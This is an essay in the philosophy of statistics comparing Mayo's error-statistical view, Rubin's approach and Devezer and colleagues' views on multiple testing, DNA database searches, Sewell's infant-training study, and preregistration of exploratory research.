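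They argue that a hunt for significant effects can succeed when there is no effect, whereas the crime sample certainly came from someone, even if the police name the wrong person. Each non-match also virtually excludes a person and, because only one person left the sample, slightly raises the probability that any remaining person did. In contrast, finding nineteen colors of jelly bean harmless does not make green more likely to be harmful. Mayo compares the DNA search to looking for a lost key, where having looked in other places first is no reason to doubt that you have found it.

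The argument assumes that an innocent person would very rarely match. How rarely depends on how many markers the laboratory can read.

### A near-unique profile and a partial one

In *People v. Puckett*, a San Francisco jury convicted John Puckett in 2008 of a 1972 murder after a database search led the police to him. The DNA sample had deteriorated, so the laboratory could read only some of the markers. According to reports of the case, about 1 in 1.1 million unrelated people would match this partial profile, and the database held about 338,000 profiles.

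If the real source is not in a database of that size, the expected number of chance matches is 338,000 / 1,100,000, or about 0.31, and the probability of at least one is about 26 percent. For a full profile shared by one person in a trillion, the same search would produce a chance match about once in 3 million attempts.

To find out what a match means for the person who matches, we also need to know how many people might have left the sample. Suppose there were 3 million, including everyone in the database, and that nothing else distinguishes them. If exactly one person in the database matches, the only other possible sources are people outside it who share the profile. The probability that the matching person is the source is then

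1 / (1 + (3,000,000 − 338,000) × m)

where m is the chance that an unrelated person matches.

| | Full profile (1 in a trillion) | Partial profile (1 in 1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one match if the source is not in the database | 1 in 3 million | 26% |
| Probability that the only match is the source | 99.9997% | 29% |
| The same probability if the police had tested only that person | 99.9997% | 27% |

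Mayo and Cox are right that the search does not weaken the match. In both columns, the probability is at least as high after a search as after a single test. But the exclusions raise it very little, from 27 to 29 percent for the partial profile, because this database covers only about a ninth of the possible sources.

The partial profile also poses a problem for Mayo's reasoning. She and Cox ask how probable it is that person *i* would fail to match if *i* were not the criminal. For the partial profile, that probability is more than 99.9999 percent, so the match seems to pass a severe test. But this calculation holds one person fixed and ignores the search that picked him out. Mayo rejected this rigid reading when Hitchcock and Sober applied it to breast-feeding. In her 2008 article, she instead judges a search by how often its rule would produce a false hypothesis. A rule that names whoever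 matches the partial profile would name an innocent person up to 26 percent of the time when the source is not in the database.

Her conditions exclude this case, because in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* she assumes a full database and extremely low rates of false matches and false non-matches. Her conclusion holds under those conditions, but I think the rarity of false matches supports it more than the certainty that the sample has a source does.

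### Multiplying by the size of the database

In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that when police find a suspect by searching a database, the match probability should be multiplied by the number of profiles searched. In Puckett's case, this Bonferroni correction turns 1 in 1.1 million into about 1 in 3. The jury reportedly heard only the first figure. An earlier committee had suggested in 1992 that laboratories use some markers for the search and base the match probability on others, which resembles choosing a hypothesis with half of the data and testing it on the rest. A deteriorated sample may not have enough markers for that.

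The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued in 1996 that multiplying is a mistake. They used the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is the source divided by its probability if he is not. In the example with 3 million possible sources, the ratio is about 1.24 million after a search and 1.1 million after a test of one person. The search makes the evidence slightly stronger because it also excludes other people.

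Philip Dawid, another statistician, asked readers to consider a database that contains everyone. If exactly one person matches, that person must be the source. Yet multiplying the partial profile's match probability by 3 million gives 2.7, which is too large to be a probability and would suggest that the match is worthless. Dawid offered the case as a test of whether readers are intuitive Bayesians or intuitive frequentists. Mayo answers that a frequentist can agree with him, because it would be absurd to consider a search less stringent when it rules out more people.

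The two calculations concern different hypotheses. Multiplying by the size of the database tests the joint null hypothesis that nobody in it is the source, while the likelihood ratio of 1.24 million concerns whether one particular man is the source. They agree once we account for how probable each claim was before the search. In the example, the probability that the source is in the database starts at about 11 percent, and a single match is 3.3 times as probable if he is in it as if he is not. The probability that a particular man is the source starts at 1 in 3 million, and the match multiplies his odds by 1.24 million. Both calculations must end at the same probability, 29 percent, because the search has excluded everyone else in the database.

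A juror can easily mistake "1 in 1.1 million" for the probability that the defendant is innocent, which is 71 percent in this example. A juror can misread "1 in 3" in the same way. If other evidence had narrowed the possible sources to 30,000 men, including the defendant, the probability that he was the source, given a match to the partial profile, would be at least 97 percent. Police usually have such evidence about a suspect they already had reason to question, but they may not have it about one found only by a search.

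Rubin's individual inference gives the first figure, 1 in 1.1 million, because that is the probability that this particular man would match by chance, however many other people the police tested. Balding and Donnelly also reject multiplying it by the number of people tested, but they consider the unadjusted figure insufficient because a juror also needs to know how many other people could have left the sample.

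### Why the number of looks matters more in one search

In the collider search, a flat stretch at 400 GeV suggests that there is no particle there, but it does not make the bump at 750 GeV more likely to be real, because a new particle need not exist anywhere in the range. In a DNA search, excluding one person does make the others more likely to be the source, because someone must have left the sample.

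As the partial profile shows, that difference can be small. The number of comparisons hardly matters for a full profile, mainly because 338,000 chances of one in a trillion add up to only about one in 3 million. The 5σ threshold gives physicists similar protection. Even with a trial factor of 1,000, a 5σ bump would have a global p-value of about 1 in 3,500. When the two teams announced the Higgs boson, they reported local significances of 5.9σ and 5.0σ and, according to Grosso and colleagues, gave the global figures as supporting information. The bump at 750 GeV was more like a partial profile, since a p-value of 1 in 21,000 is impressive for a single test but not for a search with a trial factor of 370.

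For a full DNA profile or a 5σ bump, Mayo's error rate is still many times larger than Rubin's, but both are so small that a reader would draw the same conclusion from either. At the 5 percent level, the choice of rate matters as soon as a researcher runs a second independent test.

### When using data twice does no harm

Many philosophers of science have held that data used to construct a hypothesis cannot also support it. Mayo disagrees, and her 2008 article defends her view with an example that Hitchcock and Sober had raised against her. Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimeters, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimeters long. The reading both suggests the hypothesis and supports it, because the procedure rarely produces a false hypothesis, even though it was bound to produce one that fitted the data. Mayo says that critics of using data twice often confuse the probability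 of producing a hypothesis that fits with the probability of producing a false one. A dent in her 1976 Camaro first persuaded her of her view. She looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and concluded that a car of that type had caused it, because hardly anything else could have left that shape.

She gives an example from the 1919 eclipse test of Einstein's theory, when British astronomers photographed stars near the sun. The theory predicted a shift of about 1.75 seconds of arc in the stars' apparent positions, and the rival prediction was 0.87. One set of plates, from Sobral in Brazil, gave a result near the smaller figure, but its images were blurred. The astronomers concluded from the same plates that the sun's heat had distorted the mirror feeding light to the telescope, and they gave that result little weight. Some later critics have accused them of protecting a favored theory.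 Mayo describes a procedure that would deserve the charge, in which a researcher explains away every unwelcome result with whatever extra assumption is needed. That procedure would save the theory even if it were false. But the mirror explanation could have failed. The blurring was a known effect that must have had some cause, and a distorted mirror would change the scale of the whole image, which astronomers can look for on the plates. When astronomers remeasured the blurred plates with modern equipment in 1979, they got about 1.55, much closer to Einstein's figure than to its rival.

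## The infant-training study and what exploratory research may claim

In the late 1940s the American sociologist William Sewell tested the advice that psychologists and counselors were giving parents. Drawing on Freudian theory, these experts recommended breast-feeding, a long period of nursing, gradual weaning, feeding on demand, late and easy toilet training, and no punishment for accidents. They assumed that children raised this way would grow up secure and free of neurosis. Sewell compared the personalities of children whose parents had followed such practices with those of children whose parents had not.

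*Tour III Auditing* describes the results, which Sewell published in 1952. He ran 460 significance tests, and 18 were significant at the 0.05 level. Of those 18 differences, 11 were in the direction the Freudians predicted. The statistician Leslie Kish later pointed out that chance alone would produce about 23 significant results (460 × 0.05).

Kish added that a "hunter" would report the 11 or the 18 and leave out the hundreds of misses. The evidence in the hunter's article could look overwhelming, because if no practice had any effect, the chance of getting 11 significant results in the predicted direction from only 11 independent tests would be less than one in 100 quadrillion. But in 460 two-sided tests, one would expect about 23 significant results by chance, 11 or 12 of them in the predicted direction, and Sewell found 11.

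### What Sewell could claim

None of Sewell's 46 tests comparing breast-fed and bottle-fed children was significant. Two of his 46 tests comparing gradual and abrupt weaning were significant, which is about what chance would produce. He concluded that he could not reject the null hypothesis for either comparison, or for the other practices he examined. He thought the study cast serious doubt on the psychoanalytic claims, though he recognized that a more controlled study was needed.

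Mayo praises Sewell both for allowing for the search and for publishing a negative result. She says that the study statistically falsified the presumption of a genuine effect, or came very close. The number of significant results partly supports her. If 46 of the 460 comparisons had involved real differences, each large enough for a test to have an even chance of detecting it, Sewell should have found about 44 significant results, 23 of them real and 21 due to chance. He found 18, so real differences that large cannot have been common. A few could still be among the 460, as could many differences too small for his sample to detect.

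Under Rubin's approach, the significance threshold depends on the claim. If Sewell had claimed that infant training affects at least one aspect of personality, any of the 460 tests could have supported the claim, so each would have needed a p-value of at most about 0.0001 (0.05/460). If he had made a claim about only one of the 18 significant differences, it would have rested on a single test with an error rate of 0.05. He could have made 18 such claims, although chance alone would produce about 23 significant results in 460 tests.

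Rubin would not let Sewell infer from this that the Freudians were right, because their theory is a substantive claim and the 442 nonsignificant results bear directly on it. A null result from a test strong enough to detect an effect would count against the theory. But a parent could not tell from the 0.05 that Rubin assigns to each of the 18 differences that all of them may be due to chance.

Rubin (2017), in *Do p Values Lose Their Meaning in Exploratory Analyses?*, slightly adapted a stricter rule from a 2007 article by Masaki Matsunaga. It treats all tests of the same null hypothesis as one family. For example, a researcher who uses five measures of prejudice to test whether men are more prejudiced than women, and who will accept a significant result on any of the five, must correct for multiple testing. Sewell's 46 comparisons on weaning seem to fit this description, so the two significant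 ones could support a claim about weaning only if their p-values were about 0.001 or less (0.05/46).

In his 2026 article, Rubin treats even two t tests that differ by a single outlier as tests of different statistical hypotheses. On that view, each of Sewell's 46 measures can have its own 0.05 significance level. The 2017 rule comes closer to what Sewell did, and a researcher cannot avoid it by describing each measure as a separate question.

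### Whether disclosure is enough

The statistician John Bailar recommended in 1991 that researchers simply state, as clearly as they can, which hypotheses they developed independently of the data and which they did not. He expected that readers would then know how to interpret the results. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young doubted this in 1993. Mayo agrees with them and suggests that interpreting such results is the purpose of a statistical analysis.

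Sewell's report is easy to interpret because a reader can multiply 460 by 0.05 and see that chance alone would produce about 23 significant results, more than the 18 reported. To judge one of the 18, the reader also needs its exact p-value. A p-value of 0.04 would mean almost nothing after 460 tests, while one of 0.0001 would survive the Bonferroni correction (460 × 0.0001 = 0.046). Bailar's statement would include neither the p-value nor the number of tests, so readers would know to discount a result but not by how much. Reporting both numbers would answer most of Westfall and Young's objection, at least for readers willing to do the arithmetic.

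Mayo's own advice is to report the ordinary p-value for each hypothesis and then say whether it passes a chosen adjustment. The Bonferroni correction suits a researcher who wants to make a specific claim. Someone who is only looking for leads worth following up may prefer to limit the false discovery rate. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced a procedure for this in 1995. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then finds the last one that satisfies

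p ≤ Q × (rank / number of tests)

where Q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will tolerate. That result and all those ranked above it count as discoveries.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied the procedure to 15 tests from a trial of a heart treatment. Only the three smallest p-values, for allergic reactions and two aspects of bleeding, fell below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The fourth, 0.0095, was for deaths. With Q at 0.05, its threshold was 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.013, so the researchers could also infer that the treatment reduced deaths. With Q at 0.25, nine results would pass.

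Sewell's 18 results would do badly even by this looser standard. With Q at 0.25, all 18 would pass only if every one had a p-value below about 0.01. Mayo thinks the procedure works well for screening thousands of genes, where missing a lead is a serious problem, but she does not count passing the screen as evidence about any particular gene.

### When nobody can count the tests

Sewell's tests can be counted, but most exploration doesn't produce a definite set of tests. Researchers look at their data, follow up whatever seems interesting, and stop when they have found something or run out of ideas. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot argued in 1956 that this is like running many tests, except that the number is undetermined, so nobody can correct for it.

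Rubin recounts that several advocates of preregistration have built on de Groot's argument. Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens wrote in 2014 that p-values in exploratory analysis "lose their meaning due to an unknown inflation of the alpha-level" (the alpha level is the significance threshold). Wagenmakers, who called preregistration "the price one pays for being allowed anywhere near a statistical test", concluded in 2016 that researchers who explore cannot interpret their tests meaningfully.

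Keeping a diary of every test would not solve the problem. Because of forking paths, the researcher would also need to know which tests other data would have prompted.

Suppose a researcher tests one variable after another, multiplies each new p-value by the number of tests so far, and stops when a corrected p-value is 0.05 or less. The uncorrected p-value must then be at most 0.05 on the first test, 0.025 on the second, 0.017 on the third, and so on. If no variable has any effect and the tests are independent, a researcher willing to run 20 tests will announce a false finding about 17 percent of the time, and one willing to run 100 will do so about 23 percent of the time. Without the correction, the rate for 20 tests would be 64 percent. The correction therefore greatly reduces false findings but does not keep them to 5 percent, even if every article reports the true number of tests.

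A researcher can hit the target without knowing how many tests there will be by fixing a shrinking series of thresholds in advance. If the first threshold is 0.025 and each later one is half the one before, they never add up to more than 0.05. But the thresholds soon become very strict, and the tenth test would need a p-value below 0.00005. The scheme also fails if the researcher picks the next test by looking at a graph of the same data, because a glance at a graph can amount to hundreds of comparisons.

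### Rubin's use of the unknown number

Rubin uses this problem to argue against the error statistical approach. If an uncountable search invalidates a significance test, he argues, it does so whether or not the researcher hides the search. Mayo's standard would then rule out open exploration along with p-hacking, as well as what she calls honest hunting, in which a researcher reports and corrects for every test.

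Rubin argues that significance tests keep their value in unplanned analysis because, in the formal inference approach, the reported claim determines the number of tests.

He also thinks his opponents' argument depends on a convenient choice of the family of tests. In his 2017 article, he pointed out that their distinction, in which p-values lose their meaning in exploratory work but keep it in planned work, holds only if the family is about the size of a study or an article, which he considers arbitrary. Researchers can count the tests in a single analysis even when the work is exploratory, and nobody can count all the tests in a career, planned or not.

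Rubin (2020), in *Do p Values Lose their Meaning in Exploratory Analyses?*, concedes that p values do lose their meaning for researchers who want to control the error rate across all the hypotheses in a study, including ones they could have tested, but says that researchers rarely want this. Someone who studies how self-esteem varies with gender, age, ethnicity and social class probably has no theory about all four together, and so has no reason to test the joint null hypothesis.

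Mayo's reply to Rothman answers this, because readers can use the joint null hypothesis to judge how easily a search misleads even if they don't believe that hypothesis or have a theory about it. Rubin's objection that the size of the family is arbitrary is stronger, especially when many teams explore the same data. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* warns that if successive users of a public dataset don't correct for one another's tests, they will eventually report false positives like the brain activity that an uncorrected analysis once found in a dead salmon. Each of these findings would look legitimate by current standards. No single team can count all the tests in such a case, even though none has hidden any.

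### Mayo's answer

Mayo accepts much of what Rubin says about open-ended searches, and she counts a claim as poorly tested if nobody can compute its error probability even approximately.

But she applies this judgment only to the claim, not to the exploration. In *Tour III Auditing*, she asks only that the results of exploration be "independently tested or separately defended". Researchers can test a result independently with new data, or defend it separately by explaining why the search could not easily have led to the mistake in question, as with the DNA match and the blurred eclipse plates.

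Her example of a harmless search is the work on thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in children whose mothers had taken it. Scientists wanted to reproduce the effect in an animal, and they tried one after another until they found that New Zealand rabbits would do. This resembles hunting for a significant result, but the scientists already knew that thalidomide harmed human fetuses, just as the police know that a DNA sample came from someone.

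So Mayo can answer the charge that she condemns honest exploration. Rubin's objection is stronger where researchers can't obtain new data, as with a rare disease or a historical event. In those cases they need a separate defense of their findings, and Mayo gives examples of successful defenses but no general rule for recognizing them.

### Exploratory tests that may be more compelling

Rubin (2023), in *Questionable Metascience Practices*, lists devaluing exploratory results among ten questionable practices of researchers who study science itself. He objects to calling a result more tentative just because the test was unplanned, without considering the theory, the methods and how openly the study was reported.

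He and the psychologist Chris Donkin had made the case at length in 2022. They argue that the same data can both suggest a hypothesis and test it, as long as the reasoning is not circular, and that readers can detect circular reasoning from the argument itself, without knowing when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher finds that older volunteers benefit most from valerian, then notices that an established account of aging and sleep predicts this. The account does not depend on the new data, even though the researcher looked for it after seeing the result.

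Rubin and Donkin also claim several advantages for unplanned tests. A researcher who has published a plan may become attached to it and resist good criticism, a problem they call commitment bias. A lucky guess in a registered plan can give a theory credit for predictive power it lacks, which they call prophecy bias. They argue that exploratory work avoids both, gives researchers less reason to falsify data, and lets peer reviewers suggest analyses. They claim only that exploratory tests can be more compelling, not that they usually are.

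This seems right about explanations. A well-supported theory that accounts for an unexpected result can make the result more believable than a planned test of a poor theory would. It is less reassuring about whether the result arose by chance. If the researcher could have found an equally plausible explanation for a benefit among women, heavy drinkers, or people with insomnia, then finding one for the older volunteers does little to rule out chance. Rubin and Donkin accept that a hypothesis able to predict anything may deserve a lower rating. To decide how much to lower it, a reader has to ask which other results the researcher would have accepted as support.

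### Valid tests on data used twice

Wagenmakers and his coauthors wrote in 2012 that a "statistical law" allows researchers to use data only once to test hypotheses. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues replied in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) that no such law exists. An ordinary t test uses the same data to find the average and to estimate how much the scores vary, and it is valid because statisticians worked out the distribution of the resulting statistic. Devezer and her colleagues argue that researchers may use data any number of times, even to choose the hypothesis, if the calculation accounts for each use.

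They illustrate this with a researcher who compares two groups, sees which has the higher average, and only then hypothesizes that this group's population average is higher. With the usual one-sided cutoff of 1.645 standard errors, such a test rejects a true null hypothesis 10 percent of the time, as in the valerian study when the researcher would have reported a finding in either direction. Conditioning on which group had the higher average raises the cutoff to 1.96, the same as in a two-sided test.

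Rubin disagrees about this case. In a 2022 article that he summarizes on his blog, he argues that a researcher who runs a one-sided test in each direction needs no correction, since each decision concerns one directional hypothesis. Each test does have a 5 percent error rate, but if the two populations have the same average, the researcher will announce a difference 10 percent of the time. Devezer and colleagues count a test chosen this way as invalid unless the researcher adjusts it. They thus agree with Rubin that nobody needs a plan, and with Mayo that the error rate must reflect how the data shaped the test.

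They also simulated a million hypothesis tests for each of several ways of working. In one, the researcher planned nothing, chose the direction of the hypothesis after seeing the data, and built the reference distribution by shuffling the same data in a way that accounted for that choice. The error rate matched the stated level. When the shuffling did not account for the choice, the error rate was up to twice the stated level. In a third, the researcher followed a preregistered test exactly, but the test assumed normally distributed data and the data came from other distributions. The error rate exceeded the stated level at some thresholds. A plan is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test.

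These results apply when the researcher can state a rule for how the data influenced the choice, as the selective inference methods in the jelly bean case also require. "Test the side that is ahead" is such a rule, but "look around until something seems interesting" is not. Devezer and colleagues accept that nobody can yet define exploration precisely enough to derive its error rates, but they deny that exploration excuses bad statistics. Repeated misuse of tests can produce any number of patterns in the same data, and most will have no explanation worth finding. They prefer to explore with graphs, methods that do not depend heavily on assumptions, and multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all the reasonable versions of an analysis and report how the results vary.

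They add that people use "confirmatory" in conflicting ways, to mean that a test is a formal procedure, that somebody registered it, or that its error rate is correct.

### Plans that change

Preregistration might still help readers see how the analysis came about. Lakens argued in 2019 that its purpose is to let others judge how well a test could have shown a prediction to be false. A reader who compares the plan with the article can find tests that were planned but not reported.

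Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) collects the evidence. One survey found at least one departure in 59 percent of 98 psychology studies, and another found departures in 93 percent of 27. The figure was 84 percent for 92 neuroscience articles and 87 percent for 31 trials of exercise for cancer patients. Across the five fields the paper covers, about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans. Advocates of preregistration do not regard this as a scandal, and describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison".

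Lakens argued in 2024 that departing from a registered plan can make a test more severe if the planned analysis would have been invalid. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t test, which assumes that scores are equally spread out in both groups, then finds that they are not and switches to Welch's t test, which does not need that assumption. Lakens wants other scientists to judge such a change by asking what other defensible analyses the researcher could have chosen, and whether those would have given the same result.

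Rubin replies that this reintroduces the unknown error rate. Mayo's error rates describe repetitions of the whole procedure. If the procedure allows departures from the plan, some repetitions will use Student's test, others will use Welch's, and others will need changes nobody has thought of. The number of possible tests is unknown, so the error rate is too. He extends the argument to studies that follow their plans exactly, because the researchers would have changed the plan if the data had been different. A researcher who forbids all departures can compute an error rate, but will sometimes run an invalid test. Rubin thinks strict plans suit factory quality control, where people know their process thoroughly, better than they suit science.

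The Welch example does not support him well. When the two groups are equal in size, both tests give the same t statistic and Welch's never gives a smaller p-value, so switching to it cannot add false positives. When the groups differ in size, keeping to the planned Student's test can be much worse than switching. With 20 people in one group and 60 in the other, and scores in the smaller group twice as spread out, Student's test rejects a true null hypothesis about 15 percent of the time and Welch's about 5 percent.

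Rubin acknowledges that researchers who make such changes are seeking a valid test, not a desired result. Their aim matters to the calculation as well as to the ethics, because the familywise formula he uses applies to researchers who will accept a significant result from any of the tests, not to those who choose a test by the spread of the scores. The exact error rate may be unknown, but we can often tell whether it is near 5 percent, and Mayo requires only an approximate figure.

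Rubin's argument is stronger when a departure both improves the analysis and lowers the p-value. If removing some careless participants makes the result significant, the researcher may have been following a sound rule or reacting to a disappointing result. Rubin complains that an error statistician then has to investigate the researcher's private motives. A plan can reduce the need for this by naming the condition in advance, such as excluding anyone who fails two attention checks. No plan can name every condition, so when a change wasn't planned, readers have to ask what the results would have been without it.

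Mayo's blog post of August 2026, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, supports this use of plans. She agrees with Lakens that the reason for preregistration is severity, and that an unplanned analysis is therefore acceptable when the claim has still passed a severe test. Preregistration is also a social arrangement that lets critics audit a claim, and she thinks such arrangements help make severity work in practice. On that account, a registered plan with a disclosed departure is still useful because critics can see the change, ask for the reason and rerun the original analysis, even if nobody can attach an exact error rate to the result.

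### What an exploratory researcher should do

The positions lead to different advice for someone who has explored a dataset and found something.

| | Mayo | Rubin | Devezer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | The search as well as the result, including any stopping plan | The claim, its test and the reasons for both, with open data, materials and code | The analysis, its assumptions and every choice that depended on the data |
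| What to correct | The p-value, at least roughly, for the whole search | Only a claim that any one of several significant results would have supported | Any test whose hypothesis or method the data helped to choose |
| When to call it a finding | After a severe test or a separate defense | At once as a statistical result; after critical discussion as a substantive claim | When the procedure is valid, planned or not |
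| Whether to repeat it | Yes, unless a separate defense is available | Useful, but not essential to science | Useful, but a repeated result may still be false |

Rubin asks for what he calls contemporary transparency, which means that researchers explain their current reasoning, share their data and show that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. He contrasts this with the historical transparency of a registered plan. Contemporary transparency would reveal that the self-esteem result is fragile, since anyone could put the outlier back. It would not reveal that a researcher had searched through other outcomes and deleted them from the shared file, and Rubin accepts that a plan may help when researchers are less open than they should be.

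The doubts about repetition have a real basis, because a new sample protects against luck but not against a bad measure. Devezer and colleagues simulated data in which each one-unit increase in one variable raises another by 20 units, but the researcher measures the first variable imprecisely. A simple analysis of 100 observations put the effect between about 8 and 12, and similar studies with the same flaw would keep producing about the same estimate, which is far too low.

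Chance was the main suspected explanation for Sewell's results, and repeating the study would have been an efficient way to check it. If none of his 18 significant differences was real, about one would have been significant again in a new group of children (18 × 0.05 = 0.9). If he had also required each difference to go in the same direction as before, fewer than half of such repetitions would be expected to give him anything to report.
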